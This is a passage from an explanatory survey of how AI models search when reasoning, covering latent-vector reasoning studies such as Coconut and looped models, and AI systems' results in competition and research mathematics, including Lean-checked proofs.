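Lawsen pointed out that many of the larger river-crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used it for six or more and counted every missing solution as a failure. They removed these cases but kept their conclusion, because the models had already failed with three pairs and a two-seat boat, which takes 11 moves. They suspect that the models had seen few worked examples of the puzzle in training.

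Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. With a two-seat boat, it solved the small puzzles easily. With four seats, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take nearly 200 moves. One pair can stay aboard the four-seat boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. This keeps everyone with their agent, so the solver doesn't need to search after the first trip.

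This method doesn't work with three seats, because two pairs don't fit in the boat. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its longest chains of thought for four and five pairs in the three-seat boat and failed most often with five, although these solutions are far shorter than the one for 100 pairs.

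## Search in hidden states instead of words

The reasoning models in these tests searched in text, where each token names one option. Some researchers think this forces models to choose too early. Before a model writes a token, its last layer produces a vector (768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2), which it uses to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "lempus" a probability of 33% and splits the rest among three other categories that Alex might belong to. Once it writes "Alex is a lempus", the next forward pass receives the same word as input as it would if the probability had been 99%. In latent reasoning, the model uses the vector as its next input instead of a word, so it can put off the choice.

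After the model writes a word, attention can still read the vectors that earlier layers computed for previous tokens, and these may contain traces of the other options. But the last layer's result gets back to the first layer only as the chosen word.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, the model uses the vector from its last layer directly as the next input. It does this a fixed number of times, using one forward pass each time, and then goes back to writing words.

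Training starts with ordinary written chains. At stage $k$, vectors replace the first $k$ written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The vectors can contain anything that helps with this prediction.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on ProsQA, a dataset of questions about invented categories. Unlike in PrOntoQA, a category can belong to several others, so the rules form a branching graph. The model has to decide which of two categories Alex belongs to, and this takes up to six steps. The table also includes GSM8K, the collection of school math word problems.

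| Between question and answer | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written chain | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut, trained without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Staged training, identical pause tokens instead of vectors | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

In one ProsQA example, the model with a written chain reached a dead end and made up a rule to continue, much as InstructGPT had done. Coconut solved the problem with two vectors. To see what the vectors contained, the researchers made the model switch to words early. After one vector, the most probable next category was "lempus", at 33%. After two, the model gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step. The first vector had not committed the model to a branch, which Hao and colleagues compare to breadth-first search.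 They also found that the model judged categories near the end of a branch more accurately than those near the start, which would make delaying the choice useful.

The results with pause tokens cast doubt on this explanation. Pause tokens are all the same, so they can't carry the last layer's result forward, yet the model did almost as well with them on ProsQA as with the vectors. Most of the gain on that task must then have come from the staged training. On GSM8K, the model scored ten points higher with the vectors than with pause tokens, but higher still with the written chain.

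### A whole search in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a vector can hold an entire breadth-first search. They give each node $v$ its own vector $u_v$ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, the model's vector after $c$ steps is

$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v.$$

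An example graph has the edges S → A, S → B, A → C, B → D and D → E, and a separate edge F → G. The question is whether S leads to E or to G.

| Step | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, B | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, E | 0.41 |

The branch through A ends at C, but the model does not need to backtrack because the same vector already contains the other branch. To answer, the model compares the vector with both targets, which gives a weight of 0.41 for E and zero for G.

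A two-layer transformer is enough for this search. The first layer copies the two ends of each edge onto a marker token in the prompt. The second layer attends from the current vector to every edge that starts at a node in that vector, and adds the node at the edge's other end. The network then removes small stray weights and makes the remaining weights equal. Each forward pass extends the search by one edge in every direction, whereas the small transformers that merged paths layer by layer extended theirs within a single pass.

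The number of vectors needed grows with the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues compare this with Merrill and Sabharwal's written chain of about $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, which may not be the shortest possible. In the hidden search, every node needs a separate direction, so the vector needs more dimensions as the number of possible nodes grows. A single vector records which nodes the search has reached, but not the routes it took.

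A two-layer network trained from scratch on ProsQA questions of three or four steps reached nearly 100% accuracy when it reasoned with hidden vectors. With written chains, the same network reached about 75%, and a twelve-layer network reached 83%. The hidden vectors were more similar to reachable nodes than to unreachable ones, and most similar to nodes on the correct path. The training examples showed only the correct path, so the network learned to represent the other branches without seeing them explored.

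### Reversals in a looped model

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for backtracking in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. A looped model runs its vectors through the same few layers many times before it writes a token. Huginn's developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so its final layers can turn the vector into word probabilities after any repetition. Cui and Ye read these probabilities at each of 30 steps on 260 four-choice questions, reordering the options 25 times for each question.

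Huginn was told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are. Its leading answer was at first "fish" and later "echinoderm". Cui and Ye count a reversal when one option leads for at least three steps in a row, and another later leads for at least three and is the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

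Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, probably in relative terms. About 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer, so a relative difference of 34% would put accuracy in the remaining cases at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put it at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The comparison doesn't show that reversals cause success, because the cases with and without them involve different questions. Those without a reversal include questions where Huginn couldn't improve on its first guess. Reversals may be common on questions that the model can answer but where a similar-sounding option is the most probable at first. A causal test would block the reversal on the same question and measure whether accuracy fell. Cui and Ye did manipulate the wrong options, and Huginn's probabilities took 54% more steps to settle when those options were plausible than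 when they were unrelated to the question. This shows that the options affect how long the model takes, but not how much reversals help.

Nearly half of the reversals ended on a wrong answer. With enough repetitions, revision can lower accuracy. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a looped Sudoku solver solved 62.2% of puzzles at its peak, but 58.1% when it ran four times as long. In the second half of the run, it changed 77 predictions per puzzle, and the number of wrong cells rose slightly.

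Huginn is also unusual among looped models. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight of them in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Six reached their final prediction in the first repetition for 76% to 89% of tokens, while Huginn did so for only 33%. None of the models changed its predictions noticeably more often on harder competition problems, which counts against the idea that looped models generally search longer on harder problems. Huginn did change its predictions more often on arithmetic with longer numbers.

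Huginn's loop was also a poor substitute for written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on GSM8K problems. When Huginn answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 repetitions of the loop to 4.9% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking.

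### Trained on six steps, tested on twelve

Better evidence of a hidden search comes from Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*. They trained five versions of one small transformer from scratch on 400,000 graph questions like those in ProsQA, with answers 3 to 6 steps from the start. They then tested the versions on distances of 7 to 12 steps. The versions differ in what happens between question and answer:

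- **Direct.** The model answers at once.
- **Written chain.** It writes a proof first.
- **Pause tokens.** It processes six identical tokens.
- **Full latent.** It produces six vectors in the manner of Coconut, and can still read the question when it answers.
- **Bottleneck latent.** It also produces six vectors, but has to answer from these alone.

On the distances used in training, both latent versions were nearly perfect, and the pause-token and written-chain versions also did well. On longer distances, the bottleneck version did best, slightly ahead of the full latent version. The pause-token and direct versions did clearly worse, and the written-chain version did worst.

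Cheng and Zhang traced the failures to shortcuts. In the training graphs, the correct target tends to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one, and the right first step tends to lead to a node with few incoming and many outgoing edges. Reversing the first pattern without changing the answer reduced the accuracy of the direct and pause-token versions. Reversing the second reduced the accuracy of the written chain, which had learned to choose its first step greedily from a node's edge counts. The latent versions were much less sensitive to either change. ProsQA has the same patterns, which may help explain why GPT-2 could answer 76.7% of its questions without intermediate steps.

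To find out whether the latent versions really search forwards, Cheng and Zhang swapped edges. Suppose a graph contains two chains:

- R → A1 → A2 → A3 → A4
- S → B1 → B2 → B3 → B4

The question is whether R leads to A4 or B4. In a second graph, A1 leads to B2 and B1 leads to A2, so the correct answer changes from A4 to B4. Everything else stays the same, including how many edges each node has. The researchers ran the model on both graphs and replaced one vector in the first run with the vector from the same place in the second. The model then computed the remaining vectors from the original graph.

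If the search has not passed A1, the vectors from both runs should contain the same nodes, and the transplant should change nothing. If the search has reached B2 in the second run, the model should continue from the transplanted vector along the original B chain and answer B4. Swaps near the start should therefore affect early vectors, and deeper swaps only later ones. The bottleneck version showed this pattern clearly, the full latent version less clearly, and the pause-token version not at all. For eight-step problems with a swap at the fourth step, transplanting the most effective vector made the model choose the other answer about 70 percentage points more often.

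This is strong evidence that one small network searches in its hidden states, but much weaker evidence that vectors are better than words for searching. The written-chain version trained only on shortest proofs, which contain no dead ends or backtracking. On Mirtaheri and colleagues' bridge graphs, training on full written searches removed the same weakness. Cheng and Zhang's test doesn't include a written chain that backtracks, and the written chains in the experiments of Hao's and Zhu's groups also followed only a correct path.

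The longer problems also came from a different graph generator, which gave the correct and wrong targets chains of equal length. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the graphs' new shape rather than the greater distance.

### Do the vectors affect the answer?

Pretrained models can show signs of a hidden search without performing one. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the Coconut analysis on GPT-2 and added a version with pause tokens. As the number of intermediate positions grew, both versions concentrated their probability on the nodes that led to the target, as a breadth-first search would. The pause-token version did this without feeding any vectors back into the model.

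They then removed the vectors altogether. Coconut hardly needed them on ProsQA, where its accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%, but on GSM8K its accuracy dropped from 35.7% to 7.7%. A model may stay accurate without the vectors because it has another way to reach the answer, so the researchers also ran a test that left them in place. They gave the model a question with a different answer and replaced parts of its internal state with those from the original question. On ProsQA, replacing the state at the prompt brought back the original answer, while replacing the vectors had no effect. Strongly amplifying certain directions in the vectors could still change the answer, so Aswal and colleagues describe the vectors' influence as a matter of degree.

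Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same on ProsQA in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer was already dominant in the models' internal predictions before the first vector, so the models had apparently solved the problem in a single forward pass and then copied the answer forward. ProsQA problems take at most six steps, so the models have little need for more than one pass.

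Networks trained from scratch, by contrast, scored much lower without their vectors. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without them, and a twelve-layer network scored 91.2% and 34.1%. The two-layer network's vectors gave weight to the correct next node and to its alternatives, as Zhu and colleagues' theory predicts. At about 15 million parameters, width mattered more than depth. A network with two wide layers scored 96.0%, and one with twelve narrow layers scored 72.4%. This also fits the theory, in which every node needs its own direction in the vector.

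Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think pretraining causes the difference, because it rewards a model for settling on one token in its last layers. When they fed Pythia-1B an equal mixture of several tokens, its final predictions were more one-sided the longer the model had trained. However, the networks trained from scratch also had a simpler vocabulary and different training targets, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

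These results don't contradict Cheng and Zhang, whose network also started from random weights. Their transplant test showed that the vectors affect the answer, which Hao and colleagues could not show by reading the vectors.

### The largest models tested

| Finding | Largest model |
|---|---|
| A hidden search traced by changing the vectors | 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers, one synthetic task |
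| Accuracy on ProsQA depends on the vectors | 12 layers, trained from scratch |
| Reversals between hidden steps | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters, four-choice questions |

Researchers have trained larger models with Coconut, such as Qwen3-4B in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026). But a model may use the method without searching.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a negative result with the largest model in these studies, the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They tested it with Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training and feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting hidden states were almost identical to those produced by feeding back only the most likely token, with an average similarity of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The model usually put nearly all its probability on one token, so the average contained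 little else. When the model was uncertain, the alternatives were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks, not different ways of solving the problem.

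## Competition and research mathematics: tree search, long reasoning and parallel attempts

The Game of 24 has 36 possible first moves, but someone starting a proof can introduce any definition, auxiliary quantity or intermediate claim, so nobody can list all the options. This is partly why DeepSeek's tree search over prose stalled. Since 2024, AI systems have nevertheless solved competition problems and then open research problems. Their methods range from a tree search with a computer check on every step to a single prompt, and developers have described some methods in much more detail than others.

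### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system Google DeepMind built to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A state in this search consists of the statements still to be proved, called goals, and the facts available to prove them. A step is a tactic, a short command that proves a goal or replaces it with others. Lean rejects any tactic that isn't logically justified, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

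Suppose the goal is to prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$. One tactic splits the goal into two cases, $n$ even and $n$ odd, and simple arithmetic proves both. Another tactic uses the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even to replace the goal with two new ones, that $n^2$ is even and that $n$ is even. Lean accepts this step because the new goals together imply the original. But both are false when $n$ is odd, so this branch cannot lead to a proof. Like the solver in LogicTrack, Lean guarantees that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

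AlphaProof therefore needs a way to choose among valid steps. It follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, in which a neural network both suggests moves and rates positions for the tree search. Only one of the available tactics has to work, but if a tactic splits a goal, the solver has to prove every part, a complication that the number puzzles don't have.

The network learned by reinforcement from proofs that Lean accepted. To provide enough training problems, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a faulty translation is usable, since Lean can still check a proof of the resulting statement. Lean's reliable checking of finished proofs probably explains much of why this training worked where DeepSeek's had not.

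AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

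For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof spent part of that time generating many variants, trying to prove them, and training on the results before it returned to the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Training on easier versions of a problem had also made path-star graphs learnable for small transformers. The Olympiad result therefore reflects both tree search and retraining, and the score alone doesn't show how well the search would have done with a fixed network.

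### The 2025 Olympiad in ordinary prose

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with language models that wrote their proofs in prose. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in the online post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said that the company's experimental reasoning model had worked under the contestants' rules, with the official problem statements, two sessions of four and a half hours, and no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said it had used only general-purpose techniques.

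That rules out a proof checker like Lean as a guide to the search, but not parallel sampling, because a model can write many proofs in four and a half hours and choose one itself. OpenAI did not say at the time how many attempts the model had made or how it had chosen among them.

Google DeepMind said its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Unlike best-of-n, such a method can use an idea from one attempt to complete another. Google did not say how many solutions the system explored in parallel or how it combined them. Google gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions. A commenter on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* thought this meant Google's entry was engineered more specifically for the task than OpenAI's.

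The gold medals are weak evidence of how deeply these models could search. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. The advance was more in how the systems worked, since models could now write correct proofs within the contestants' time limit without a formal language or an external search tree.

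### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth, in finite time.

Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises OpenAI's account of the search. Groups of agents (copies of a model that each work on a task over many steps) explored different variants of the problem. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. An intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, went back into the search, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex consolidated insights between the groups. The agents reached a proposed solution after 88 hours,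 and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent. This differed from repeated sampling because OpenAI's groups, unlike the short chains on the bridge graph, could pass on their findings, so later attempts could start from earlier results. The full formal check came only at the end, whereas AlphaProof gets a verdict on every tactic. OpenAI's figures don't show whether 100 agents would also have found the proof, given more time.

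The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a rival proof. Shepherd reports that Buckmaster questioned whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. If they had, people supplied some of the ideas, and the 88 hours leave out part of the search. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the two announced a stronger result of their own in November.

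### About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each

OpenAI's next large release used a much simpler setup. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

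*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the 372 results. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The problems include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as most important in mathematics. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement, so the model had to construct an argument.

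These results refute the claim that models that reason sequentially cannot solve problems that need deep search. A few of the 372 might have had short solutions that nobody had looked for, but that is much less likely for problems that specialists had worked on for years. The failures of 2025 on long graph paths and the Tower of Hanoi were real, but they did not show a general limit on what such models could find.

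A single agent can write many chains of thought, so these results don't show that one unaided chain is enough. Each result took on average about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. One million tokens would fill 15 chains of the maximum length DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero, and 20 million would fill about 300. An agent could use the tokens on one long sequence with summaries along the way, on parallel attempts, or on writing and running programs. The token total doesn't show which of these very different searches took place.

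OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, each with a summary of the model's attempts that it calls a reasoning trace. Leech and colleagues object to the name because the text is compressed. A summary may show that an approach failed, but readers can't use it to count dead ends or measure how often the model returned to an abandoned idea, as Feng and colleagues did with complete traces.

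An earlier set of results cost even less. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the formal proofs. The price doesn't show how many other problems the model had tried without success. That number is roughly known for the October release, where the model produced results on about 9% of its problems. The rest may have needed more attempts, a different prompt, or ideas that the model could not find.

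Selecting the correct proofs was a large part of the work. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. If the model had written one wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems on which it got no result, these 17 known faults would mean that about one wrong proof in 200 got through. The true rate may be higher, since the model may often have admitted that it had no proof. But some combination of the model, Lean and OpenAI's staff evidently rejected bad proofs well, whereas repeated sampling on Countdown needed a perfect checker to reject wrong answers. Lean cannot have done all the checking, because only 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof.

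### The Riemann hypothesis

People had a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

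In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes having seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting and steering the search towards a similar situation in the full problem. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov for a related problem about polynomials. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a factor is repeated, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the argument with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which stands in for some multiplicity. Claude proposed using about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or 1,000 lifts for the first million numbers. A search program that only ranked familiar short steps would have been unlikely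 to try such a long chain.

The timeline that Mowshowitz describes runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge and Claude started from a result that OpenAI had announced. They changed course at least once, on 20 October, when they switched permanently to a different function for counting primes. Alpöge plans to write up the argument properly later. Until then, it is hard to say how many approaches the pair abandoned or how much of Claude's work ran in parallel.

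Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that a mathematician's guidance mattered in this case and that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim but cannot establish the second, because there was no comparable run without Alpöge. An expert who picks the right region to search can spare a model an enormous number of branches, though the model may still do most of the searching inside that region.

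### Proofs too long to write without a checker

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At that length, even a tiny rate of uncorrected errors would almost certainly invalidate the proof. But when the checker rejects a file, the model can try again until the file passes.

Claude had already worked at this scale on a proof that people had found. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September Claude wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines in 11 days with limited human guidance. The published proof supplied the argument, so most of the task was execution, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude also had to find the argument.

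A proof that Lean accepts could still prove the wrong statement or exploit a fault in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both possibilities. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

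Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found no errors or additional assumptions. Rubinstein also checked a much shorter version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote with Claude and posted on 25 November. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The first valid path to the goal was therefore far longer than necessary. The checker could certify it because it tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of length.

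For people who want to follow the argument, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true."
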